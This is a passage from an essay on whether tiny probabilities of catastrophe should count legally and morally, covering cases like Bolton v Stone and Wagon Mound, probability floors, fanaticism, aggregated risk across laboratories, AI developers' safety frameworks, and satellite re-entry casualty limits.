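The laboratory run's risk of 1 in 100 million is within Stevens's range and is ten times the figure he dismissed. But both of his examples concern the death of one person, and he did not consider whether a one in a billion chance of killing a whole city would be significant. His opinion is therefore consistent with a threshold that falls as the harm grows. A defendant could still use the water example to argue that some risks of death are too small to matter legally, whereas *Ethyl* contains no comparable figure.

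Both rulings interpret statutes that let agencies prevent harm, not statutes that punish it. A court that convicts too readily may send someone to prison, while regulating too early imposes costs on an industry. If a 1 in 1 billion risk of a harm is too small to justify a workplace rule, it would be surprising if imposing that risk could make someone a criminal.

### Safety frameworks for AI

Developers of the most advanced AI systems have mostly written their own limits. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, policies for managing catastrophic risks. These mostly use capability thresholds. When a model can do something dangerous, such as giving meaningful help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, the company is supposed to add safeguards or stop.

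A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the chance of a disaster also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well the safeguards work. Two companies could use the same threshold and accept very different risks, so a threshold does not limit risk the way the FAA's table does.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability.

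Some AI companies only partly explained how they would trade severity against probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it was unclear how probable a harm the company would accept. xAI set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but did not specify a tolerance for losing control of an AI system. NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but did not seem to apply the formula to particular scenarios. For comparison, an accident with 1,000 deaths would need a probability below 1 in 100,000 a year on the British line and below 1 in 1 billion on the Dutch one.

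OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices. Under Anthropic's clause, if another developer built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would add little to the total risk. An airline could not use that argument to justify flying with worse equipment.

Companies have a reasonable excuse for not giving probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the methods used for reactors and aircraft assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed, so a figure such as 1 in 1 million could be little more than a guess. But a company can state the risk it would accept without knowing the risk it is taking. As Stelling and colleagues argue, a company that states no tolerance still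 chooses one through its safeguards, and outsiders then find it hard to challenge the choice or notice when the company relaxes it.

Later work gives little sign that this has changed. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the review. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still found that new AI safety practices were often inconsistent with established risk management. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. They did not score each company's framework, so they may have missed an exception.

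Legislators have also specified the harm more precisely than the probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law requires large developers to assess such risks and publish how they manage them, but lets each developer decide how much risk is too much. The British criterion also starts at 50 deaths, but the regulator added a probability limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

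## Whether a probability can be too small to count

If the Dutch criterion for hazardous sites were extended to an accident that killed everyone alive, it would permit one about every 10^23 years. Nobody could show that an experiment met such a limit, but two simple rules would make that unnecessary. One sets a floor, or de minimis threshold, and treats any probability below it as zero. If the floor were high enough, a laboratory's director would never have to consider a 1 in 100 million risk. The other rule holds that extinction is so terrible that imposing any chance of it above zero is reckless, which would prevent a director from ever approving a run.

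### A cricket ball and an oil spill

In 1947, a batsman at the Cheetham Cricket Club in England hit a ball out of the ground, and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road almost 100 yards away. The top of the club's fence stood 17 feet above the pitch, and balls had reached the road only about six times in roughly thirty years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Lord Porter reasoned that a remote possibility of injury cannot be enough for negligence, since otherwise nobody could safely drive a car or fly an airplane.

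Lord Reid, who also sat in the case, later remarked that a mathematician might have expected such an injury only once in so many thousand years. If we take that to mean 5,000 years, the annual risk was 1 in 5,000. If all risks below that level were too small to count, the laboratories would be excused. The risk from a run is 20,000 times smaller, and even the corrected risk of 1 in 990,000 is about 200 times smaller.

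Lord Reid himself ruled out that use of the case in 1966, when he gave the Privy Council's judgment in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, an appeal from Australia. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* had carelessly spilled a large amount of fuel oil into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two ships. The wharf's manager stopped the work, but let it resume after he asked for advice and was told the oil was safe. Two days after the spill, the oil caught fire and badly damaged both ships, probably because hot metal had fallen on something floating in it.

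The trial judge found that a ship's officers would have thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, and he rejected the claim of negligence. The Privy Council disagreed. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only with "some valid reason", such as the considerable expense of removing it. The *Wagon Mound*'s engineer had no such reason to ignore the risk of fire, since spilling the oil was an offense and a waste of money.

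The Privy Council still allowed people to ignore a possibility so "far-fetched" that no reasonable person would pay attention to it, but it set no numerical threshold. A director would find it hard to call an accident far-fetched after reading a safety report that described how it could happen and gave its probability. The director would then need a valid reason for going ahead. Avoiding the loss of a $10 billion run might qualify, but it would not justify leaving out a precaution that cost almost nothing.

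Both cases concern negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness. Ignoring a risk can hardly be a crime if it is not even negligent under *Bolton*, but it may be negligent under *Wagon Mound* and still fall well short of a crime.

### A dye with a 1 in 19 billion risk

American judges usually presume that Congress did not mean to regulate trivial matters. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit found the Delaney Clause too rigid for that presumption. The clause, part of a 1960 law, barred any color additive that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found to "induce cancer in man or animal". Two dyes used in cosmetics, Red No. 19 and Orange No. 17, had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists estimated a user's lifetime risk of cancer at most at 1 in 9 million for the red dye and 1 in 19 billion for the orange one. The FDA approved both, claiming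 that it could disregard any lifetime risk below 1 in 1 million.

Judge Williams agreed that the risks were trivial. According to industry figures he cited, a person would run a 1 in 1 million risk by eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days. Spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington would carry the same risk, because Denver gets more cosmic radiation. But a House committee had considered and rejected letting officials permit minute amounts of a carcinogen. The court held, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for trivial risks.

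If all 8 billion people alive used the orange dye, it would cause less than one case of cancer on average. A laboratory run exposes each person to about 190 times that risk, and the harm is death rather than illness. This comparison does not show that American law forbids the run. Williams thought the rule made sense because Congress was alarmed about cancer, saw little value in colorful cosmetics, and could change the law if it worked badly. None of these reasons applies to valuable research under a general criminal statute.

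Congress repealed a related ban on some cancer-causing pesticides in processed foods and allowed residues with a cancer risk of up to 1 in 1 million (Turner 2011). According to Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has also let agencies treat some small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Phillips-Robins argues that agencies should not ignore a catastrophic risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

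Williams also noticed that a strict rule can make people less safe. The law banned dyes that caused cancer but not every dye that was toxic in some other way. A manufacturer that could not use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might therefore switch to a toxic one with a 1 in 10 million risk.

### The case for a floor

Mathematicians proposed probability floors long before regulators did. In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The French naturalist Buffon later suggested a floor of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. Buffon thought no such man worried about it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, name Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent defenders of the idea, which Monton called Nicolausian discounting.

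The main attraction of a floor is that it stops people from extracting enormous sacrifices just by describing enormous stakes. Suppose a stranger tells the director that a demon will kill 10^40 people unless the laboratory hands over $10 billion. Even if the chance that the stranger is right is only 1 in 10^30, refusing would result in 10 billion expected deaths. A director whose floor is above that probability can still refuse.

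Ignoring risks below some probability floor also saves time. *Why De Minimis? (2007)*, a law paper, argues that such a floor can be justified only by limits on how much people can consider, because a policymaker who could think about everything would have no reason to ignore anything. The paper adds that it is unclear which floors real policymakers should use, or even how to find out.

One possible floor is the probability at which the expected harm equals the cost of thinking about it. Suppose an hour's thought costs $100 and would always remove the danger. At $10 million per life, a risk to one person is worth the hour only if the chance of death is above 1 in 100,000. For a risk to all 8 billion people, the floor is 1 in 800 trillion. A floor set this way falls in proportion as the harm grows, like the break-even probability, and the risk from one run is 8 million times the floor for a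 risk to everyone.

### Cutting a risk into pieces

People can also get under a fixed floor by dividing a risk. Suppose the floor is 1 in 1 million and an experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the world. The director splits it into twenty sessions, each with a 1 in 2 million chance. Every session is below the floor, so the director is allowed to ignore the risk from each one, although together they are as dangerous as the original experiment.

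Buffon's floor fails in the same way. A man who ignored a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day would never write a will, even though his chance of dying within a year would be about 3.6 percent.

A person who ignores risks below a floor can also buy protection and then give it up. In January, the director buys a $10 million shield that would remove the danger from all twenty sessions, because the risk for the year is above the floor. On the morning of each session, somebody offers the director $100 to leave the shield off. The director accepts because that day's risk, 1 in 2 million, is below the floor. By December, the director has spent $10 million, collected $2,000 and run every session without protection.

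Adding up the risks before applying the floor keeps many small risks from being ignored, but it is hard to know which risks to include. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argued that a floor will either lead people to ignore things they should not ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or be impossible for ordinary people to use. A factory owner who ignored each person's 1 in 100 million risk from the fumes would be ignoring about 80 deaths. An owner who added up the risks to everyone would count those deaths, but might also have to include next year's fumes, the owner's other factories, and other companies' factories. Nobody has the information to add up every danger that might belong in the total.

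Even a single outcome can be divided into many improbable ones by describing it in more detail. Beckstead and Thomas considered a one in two chance of ten more years of happy life. Each of the countless slightly different ways to spend those years is extremely unlikely, so a person who ignored every improbable outcome would see no value in the offer. A world-ending accident could likewise be divided into a million improbable outcomes according to the microsecond in which it starts.

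To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas constructed a better version of the theory, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best. It then sets aside the worst outcomes whose combined probability is below the floor, does the same with the best outcomes, and uses both groups only to break ties. Describing the accident in finer detail no longer makes a difference, because every version of it is at the bad end and their probabilities are added together.

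Tail discounting still gives absurd results near the floor. If the floor is 1 in 1 million, a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of killing everyone counts as less bad than a 1 in 999,999 chance of killing one person. Beckstead and Thomas did not consider such a view tenable. The floor would also matter in practice. At the corrected risk of 1 in 990,000, the run has an expected loss of about $81 billion. If a new study lowered the estimate to 1 in 1,010,000, the expected loss would drop to zero.

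A vague floor would make the jump less sudden. The threshold could also do without a number. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends a threshold based on how abnormal an outcome would be, not how improbable. A particular lottery ticket is unlikely to win, but its winning would not be abnormal, since some ticket has to win. The idea resembles Lord Reid's far-fetched possibility. It also sensibly counts the risk from the Russian roulette machine that almost never fires, because the machine would be working normally when it fired.

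Smith's theory is less reassuring about experiments. If current physics is right, an experiment that destroyed the world would be about as abnormal as any event could be. A director applying the theory might then ignore the danger even if there was a fair chance that current physics was wrong. Lundgren and Stefánsson have also raised three objections to the theory, which Smith tries to answer in his paper.

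### The devil's tickets

These problems are good reasons to reject a fixed floor. But without a floor we may face fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous stakes outweigh every other consideration. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 percent of the time. He then offers 100 years at 99.9 percent of the previous chance, and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and reduce the chance by the same proportion.

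Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each seems well worth accepting. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

There are only three possible responses. The person can refuse one of the exchanges, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. The person can accept them all and be content with the last ticket. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless, though not in the criminal-law sense, so "fanatical" is a less confusing word. Or the person can say that the last ticket is worse than the first even though every exchange was an improvement. This denies transitivity, the principle that a series of improvements must lead to something better than the starting point.

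A timid person has to say, at some point in the series, that no prize could be big enough to make up for a 0.1 percent reduction in its probability. This might be because there is an upper limit to how good things can be, but then the importance of what we do would depend on places we can never affect. If many wonderful lives in distant galaxies had already brought the world close to the limit, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

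Even with an upper limit on value, a theory can favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagined a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation hid a terrible past. If the past was good, total value is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds very little. It might therefore be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the past was terrible.

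A fanatical person avoids those results but has trouble with gambles like the St. Petersburg game. The game offers a 1 in 2 chance of a prize worth 2, a 1 in 4 chance of a prize worth 4, a 1 in 8 chance of a prize worth 8, and so on forever. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the game is worth more than any prize it could pay. A player would therefore trade any winnings, however large, for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas showed that similar games create problems for every fanatical theory, including those that do not use expected value. A fanatical person would also give up any finite benefit for the slightest chance of an infinite one.

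Someone who doubts fanaticism may still have to act on it. Many philosophers would handle uncertainty about values by weighting each theory by its probability of being true. On that approach, anyone who gives fanaticism any chance of being right will end up acting like a fanatic.

Someone who denies transitivity is easy to exploit. They would pay the devil a little for each of the 50,000 exchanges, pay again to get the first ticket back, and then be willing to repeat the whole series. Beckstead and Thomas were not inclined to deny transitivity and said little about this option, which has a large literature.

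All three responses are uncomfortable, but for extinction the fanatical one is less extreme than it looks. It implies that for any probability, however small, some harm would be bad enough to outweigh a given benefit, but that harm might have to be worse than extinction. Suppose that 80 quadrillion lives are at stake and each is worth $10 million. A 1 in 10^22 chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80, so a person who counts every probability, however small, could still accept that risk for a benefit of $81. Every chance of extinction would outweigh every ordinary benefit only if extinction were infinitely bad.

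### Weighing every risk without condemning it

A person can therefore give some weight to every probability without thinking that every risk is reckless. The stricter rule, on which any chance of extinction above zero is reckless, also fails because refusing to act has consequences. In an argument about people who decline to estimate probabilities, Phillips-Robins pointed out that someone at a crosswalk can cross or wait but cannot avoid choosing. Canceling the run has a very small but nonzero chance of depriving humanity of knowledge that would have stopped an asteroid or a pandemic. Under the stricter rule, the director would be reckless whether or not the run went ahead, and nobody could obey the law.

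The legal definition of recklessness is also harder to satisfy, partly because it requires awareness of the risk. Alexander and Ferzan, who would abolish the minimum probability, wrote that even Superman is culpable if he fires a gun, because kryptonite might appear and prevent him from catching the bullet. Simons replied that Superman is culpable only if he believes there is some chance of that. Most people who impose a 1 in 10^15 risk of disaster have never thought of it.

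A director who has read a safety report cannot claim to have been unaware of the risk, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that imposing it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. The director could point out that law-abiding people impose minute risks of death on strangers whenever they drive to work. That comparison helps only partly, because law-abiding people do not usually impose minute risks of extinction knowingly.

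Culpability may also fall faster than probability. In an example Simons borrowed from Leo Katz, a driver is speeding to the hospital. Knowingly killing one pedestrian to save five passengers seems worse than taking a 20 percent risk of killing one to save one passenger, although both save five lives for each expected death. If culpability does fall faster, a run with 80 expected deaths may be less culpable than a project certain to kill 80 people. That would make Kent's comparison a weaker measure of guilt, but not of danger.

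### When the dangers are unequal

The point about refusing to act is most convincing when acting and refusing are about equally dangerous, as with the dropped pencil. The dangers of running a risky experiment and of forgoing it usually differ, so the marginal risk matters, meaning the risk an act adds to what would exist without it. The table gives the marginal risk for four cases. The figures of 1 in 10^15 are invented, and the last two rows include the asteroid research, which would lower the risk of extinction by 3 in 100 million.

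| Case | Risk from acting | Risk from not acting | Effect of acting on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a pencil | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^15 | none |
| The run, with no safety benefit | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10^15 | about 80 more |
| The run, with the asteroid research | 1 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 160 fewer |
| The same, at the corrected risk | 1 in 990,000 | 3 in 100 million | about 7,840 more |

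In the second row, canceling is also dangerous, but that danger offsets only a ten-millionth of the danger of the run, so the director would still have to justify almost the whole 1 in 100 million risk. To claim that the dangers were equal, the director would need evidence of a specific way canceling could lead to extinction, just as the safety report describes a specific accident.

If extinction is only finitely bad, going ahead is not always reckless even when it is more dangerous than canceling, because the benefits may outweigh the added risk. If extinction were infinitely bad, no benefit could justify raising its probability, even by 1 in 10^30. If the director knew that the dangers of canceling were smaller, pointing to them would not justify going ahead.

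That conclusion is much narrower than the claim that every nonzero probability is reckless, because it covers only acts that raise the total risk. It would also be nearly impossible for a court to apply, because nobody can tell whether an ordinary act raises or lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10^30, so nobody is aware of raising it. The director is in a worse position because the report identifies a danger that would raise the risk and nothing comparable that would lower it.

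### One run and a cheap switch

Whether to ignore a small risk or weigh it matters most when the risk is cheap to remove. Suppose a $1,000 switch would eliminate a run's 1 in 100 million danger. A floor of 1 in 1 million would count that danger as zero and make the switch a waste of money. If there is no floor, the switch prevents 80 expected deaths, worth $800 million, and leaving it out is hard to justify.

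A director who knew all this and still refused to buy the switch would be negligent under *Wagon Mound*, and the refusal also looks like a gross deviation. A court that required a fixed minimum probability would still have to acquit. This case is a better argument against a fixed minimum than the examples about sadists and murderers, because the director's motive is ordinary thrift and the argument depends on the size of the harm.

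If there is no switch and the only alternative is to cancel, the director has a much better case for the run. The $10 billion benefit is 12.5 times the expected loss when only the living count, and a risk above zero does not by itself make the run reckless. Someone who counts 80 quadrillion lives would reject it, but should accept the same run at a risk of 1 in 10^15, because the expected loss would again be $800 million. The director would need a safety argument good enough to support a risk estimate that small.

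## Adding up small risks imposed by many actors

Twenty laboratories plan the same experiment, and a director who can justify the risk of one run has not justified the risk of all twenty. Everyone on Earth faces the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one of many risky acts causes the harm.

### From one run to twenty

Suppose twenty campers each light a fire that has a 1 percent chance of burning down the forest. Suppose also that the fires are independent, meaning that what happens to one does not change the odds for the others. The chance that none of them does any harm is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance that the forest burns. For n independent acts that each have a probability p of causing the harm:

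aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Adding the twenty risks gives 20 percent, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which two campers start a blaze. When p is tiny, such overlaps are rare, and n times p is close enough. Twenty runs at 1 in 100 million each have an aggregate risk of 1 in 5 million, or 1,600 expected deaths.

Ignoring very small chances is one of five "mistakes in moral mathematics" that the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A small chance can matter because the stakes are high or because people take it many times. In his example of high stakes, which uses the same probability as the laboratories, a single vote in a large, closely divided state might have a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The result affects the whole country, so the vote can be worth casting for other people's sake.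 To illustrate repetition, he imagined engineers who ignored a one in a million daily chance that a reactor component would fail catastrophically. With a thousand reactors, each containing a thousand such components, the chance of a catastrophe on the first day would be about 63 percent.

### When the danger depends on one unknown fact

The formula does not apply if a single unknown fact determines whether all the runs are safe or all are dangerous. Suppose the 1 in 100 million reflects only physicists' uncertainty about a law of nature, and any run will destroy the world if the law is unfavorable. The first run then carries the whole risk, because if the world survives it, the other nineteen runs are safe.

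Other cases fall in between. In each row of the table, a single run has the same 1 in 100 million risk.

| Chance that the law of nature is unfavorable | Chance that a run then ends the world | Aggregate risk of twenty runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 5.5 million |
| 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 50 million |
| 1 in 100 million | certain | 1 in 100 million |

A shared cause therefore has little effect on the aggregate risk if each run would probably be harmless even under the unfavorable law, but a large effect if a single run would cause the harm under that law. However the runs are connected, the aggregate risk is at least the risk of the most dangerous run and at most the sum of the risks of all the runs.

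The laboratories may also share a safety report. Allowing for a flaw in the argument raised the estimated risk of one run to about 1 in 990,000. If a flaw would mean a separate chance of disaster in each run, the aggregate risk of twenty runs is about 1 in 50,000. If it would mean only that physicists were wrong about a law that any run would test, the aggregate risk stays near 1 in 990,000. A regulator would need to ask the report's writers which kind of flaw they had in mind.

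### Benefits that overlap

Adding up the risks does not change the verdict if the benefits add up in the same way. Twenty independent runs that each produce a different discovery worth $10 billion have a total benefit of $200 billion and a total expected loss of $16 billion. The benefit is 12.5 times the expected loss, the same ratio as for a single run.

But suppose all twenty laboratories are looking for the same $10 billion discovery, and any one of them is sure to make it. The expected loss is still $16 billion, so the group fails the test by $6 billion, although each director can truthfully say that their own run would pass if it were the only one. (If the danger depended on a single law of nature that any run would test, the total loss would be only $800 million, and the group would pass.)

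The total can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the discovery is worth $20 billion and each run has a one in two chance of making it. One run on its own then still has an expected value of $10 billion.

| Number of runs | Total expected benefit | Total expected loss | Benefit added by the last run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $0.8 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $15 billion | $1.6 billion | $5 billion |
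| 4 | $18.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 5 | $19.4 billion | $4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 20 | about $20 billion | $16 billion | about $19,000 |

All twenty runs together pass a cost-benefit test, because their benefits are worth $20 billion and the expected deaths are valued at $16 billion. But the fifth run adds less benefit than the $800 million value of the deaths expected from it, and the twentieth adds almost none, so society should allow only four.

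It would not help to credit each laboratory with an equal share of the discovery. Parfit considered a rescue in which four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred miners out of a flooding shaft. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is twenty lives, which is more than ten, but the four would have saved the miners anyway, so the ten others die needlessly. Likewise, if ten laboratories were each certain to make the $10 billion discovery, each one's share would be $1 billion, which exceeds $800 million. All ten would pass, although nine of them are redundant. In Parfit's terms, the group is too large, and someone who believes this about a group has no moral reason to join it.

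### Two rights that make a wrong

When two runs have overlapping benefits, the second is worthwhile only if the first does not happen, so there is no paradox. A fixed threshold creates a stranger problem because it can permit each of several unrelated acts but forbid them in combination.

The best-known example comes from Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches that will each kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is causing harm innocently, and you cannot tell whether either skier is innocent. Suppose the theory lets you shoot if the chance of innocence is below 10 percent, and each skier's chance is 9 percent. You may then shoot either one, but if you shoot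 both, the chance that at least one was innocent is 17 percent, which is over the threshold.

Such thresholds violate a principle that Huemer (2010) stated in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*: if one act is permissible whether or not you do another, and the other is permissible whether or not you do the first, then doing both should be permissible. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where each act is permissible only without the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might disarm a bomb, but cutting both would set it off.

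Thresholds for recklessness can have the same defect. Under the slower version of the sliding scale, the limit for 8 billion deaths was about 1 in 9 million. The combined risk of eleven independent runs stays within that limit, and a twelfth run pushes it over, though the twelfth is no more dangerous than the others.

A natural reply is to apply the threshold to a whole course of conduct, so that you may shoot either skier but not both. Huemer objected that this would forbid any criminal justice system. Suppose courts convicted people only if the chance of innocence was 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of the 10 percent threshold. A million convictions would still include about 100 innocent people, so the chance of convicting at least one innocent person would far exceed the threshold.

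The reply becomes harder to apply when different people perform the acts. If a jury must count the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every conviction anywhere in the country. If it counts only its own members' past verdicts, a jury whose members once convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of being innocent might need to be 99 percent sure next time, while another jury needs to be only 95 percent sure.

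Huemer considered both results absurd, and they are absurd for trials. The first is less absurd for dangerous experiments, because a country has to go on convicting criminals but can do without a twelfth run of an experiment. Similarly, when an elevator is full, the next passenger has to wait, even if that person is no heavier than anyone already inside. It would be odd, though, to forbid one company from making twelve runs while allowing twelve companies to make one each, since the danger to the public is identical. Still, a criminal court could hardly blame the twelfth company's director for exceeding a limit without proof that the director knew about the other eleven runs.

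Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, replied that moral prohibitions protect individual people, not sums of people. On their view, you may shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 9 percent chance of being an innocent victim. Huemer found that under a rule of this kind, a massacre can be preferable to a single killing. Suppose a soldier could end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities to destroy, each with a million innocent residents. Each resident's risk is only 10 percent, so under the rule the soldier should let the computer pick a city. Even if the individualist reply works for the skiers, who are two different people, it doesn't justify the laboratories' risks, because all twenty runs endanger the same 8 billion people and together raise each person's own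 risk to 1 in 5 million.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, proposed judging each choice separately and applying the result to the combination. Both shots are then permissible. Tarsney admitted that this has a strange consequence if a single bullet must hit both skiers or neither. The rule forbids that single choice because it carries a 17 percent risk, but would permit the same two deaths if the skiers could also be shot one at a time. By the same reasoning, a company could start twenty runs with twenty switches but not with one switch that could only start all or none of them, even though people living with the danger have no reason to care how many switches there are.

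Huemer proposes giving up absolute thresholds and weighing each reason by its probability. A 9 percent chance of killing an innocent person then counts 9 percent as much as a certainty of doing so, and two shots that are each worth taking are also worth taking together. His argument against a fixed minimum probability is better than the slicing objection alone, because nobody in his cases is trying to evade the rule.

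### What a group does together

Even someone who weighs every probability may be unsure how to judge acts that make no difference to the outcome. Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shot made the outcome worse, given the other. Parfit thought it was a mistake to look only at the effects of each act. He proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm.

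Without some limit, that rule would make everyone a member of every harmful group. For example, the victim would also have lived if the two killers and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes Astaire.

Parfit's rule is useful if the laboratories start at the same moment and an unfavorable law of nature would make every run fatal. Each director could then say that canceling would save nobody, because any of the other nineteen runs would end the world. Under the rule, the directors act wrongly as a group if the danger outweighs the benefit. The rule is unnecessary if the runs are independent, because each one then adds 80 expected deaths.

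Four years later, in an unfinished draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit decided that he himself had been mistaken. He argued that the two killers act wrongly together but that neither acts wrongly individually, if we judge only by what actually happened. Whether either deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe. A gunman who did not know about the other expected to kill, so he is as guilty as any murderer. Two gunmen who agreed to shoot are also guilty, because each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. The case is harder if a gunman had made no agreement but was certain that the other would fire. Parfit thought that this gunman's blame might depend on his motive.

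The later view suits recklessness better because both depend on what a person believed. It also avoids a difficulty in the earlier view. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumed an easy, practical way to assign responsibility for individual acts from the total effects of a set of acts. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* tries to save the earlier rule without making mere participation wrong, but a court would still have to work out which acts belonged to the set. It is simpler, though not always easy, to ask what each director expected their own run to add.

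### "Someone else would do it anyway"

When runs are independent, canceling one lowers the aggregate risk from 20 in 100 million to 19 in 100 million. This prevents 80 expected deaths, the same number as if no other laboratory existed. A director would therefore be wrong to argue that the world will face the same danger whatever one laboratory does.

The argument is true if a rival is waiting to take over any run that a laboratory cancels. But the rival would also produce the $10 billion benefit, so the director cannot claim credit for it. If there were a 10 percent chance that nobody would take over, going ahead would add an expected loss of $80 million and an expected benefit of $1 billion, and the ratio of benefit to loss would still be 12.5. At the corrected risk, the expected loss would be about $8.1 billion, which still exceeds the $1 billion expected benefit. Because the defense reduces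 the expected loss and benefit by the same proportion, it cannot justify a run that was not already worth making.

This defense is stronger if the laboratory is safer than its rival. Suppose the rival's run would carry a 1 in 50 million risk, or 160 expected deaths. A director who makes the run instead lowers the expected deaths to 80. But if the rival makes its run anyway, the two runs together carry 240 expected deaths, so the director needs evidence that the rival would not go ahead.

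AI developers have used similar reasoning, as in Anthropic's clause about competitors without equivalent safeguards. How much risk a new model adds then depends on the baseline it is compared with. It may add almost nothing if competitors' models are already in use, but it may be part of a large increase over a world in which no developer has released such a model.

A rule that measures added risk against a baseline that moves with the market may not limit the total risk. Suppose the existing risk of a disaster is 1 percent, and a rule permits any release that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. If twenty developers in turn each raise it by exactly a tenth, the risk reaches about 6.7 percent without anyone breaking the rule. This differs from established risk management as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, in which an organization chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the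 planning stage and later judges the risk against them. With a moving baseline, the criterion loosens whenever a competitor is careless.

The developers' best argument is that some safeguards are useless unless everyone adopts them. Suppose two companies offer models that could help a terrorist, who needs only one. If neither model has safeguards, adding them to one changes nothing, because the terrorist will use the other. Parfit called a situation like this, which the companies can improve only by acting together, a flat valley. If safeguards cost nothing, each company should add them, since doing so can do no harm and will remove the danger if the other follows. If they are expensive, a company that acts alone may waste its money.

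That is a reason to seek an agreement rather than just point out the competitor's failure. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that a person in this position should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade the others if possible. A company that offered to add safeguards as soon as its competitor did would have a much better defense than one that had only made an exception for itself. The marginal baseline correctly measures how much one release changes the risk, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

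### Falling rockets and satellites

Space agencies already face this problem when satellites and used rocket stages fall out of orbit uncontrolled, because pieces may survive and hit someone. NASA recommends keeping the casualty risk from a re-entry below 1 in 10,000, but the limit applies to each object separately.

In 2000 Motorola planned to bring down the 74 satellites of the bankrupt Iridium telephone network. Ailor (2020) gives the expected casualties from each as 5.4 in 100,000, about half the limit. The chance that at least one of the 74 would hit somebody was 1 in 249. The *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021) puts the risk from each of SpaceX's original Starlink satellites at about 1 in 20,000. If SpaceX had launched all 12,000 satellites it had permission for with that design, the chance of at least one casualty would have been about 45 percent. American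 regulators had approved the satellites based on the risk from each one, before the overall risk became known. SpaceX then redesigned them to burn up completely.

Pardini and Anselmo (2026), in *The risk on the ground and in the airspace*, added up the expected casualties (E) from 2,355 uncontrolled re-entries between 2010 and 2024. They calculated the chance of at least one casualty as 1 − e^(−E), which gives nearly the same answer as the formula for independent acts when each risk is small. Three of their four models put the chance at 24 to 28 percent over the fifteen years. These totals imply an average risk of about 1 in 8,000 per object, slightly over the limit. Even if every object had been exactly at the limit, the chance would have been 21 percent.

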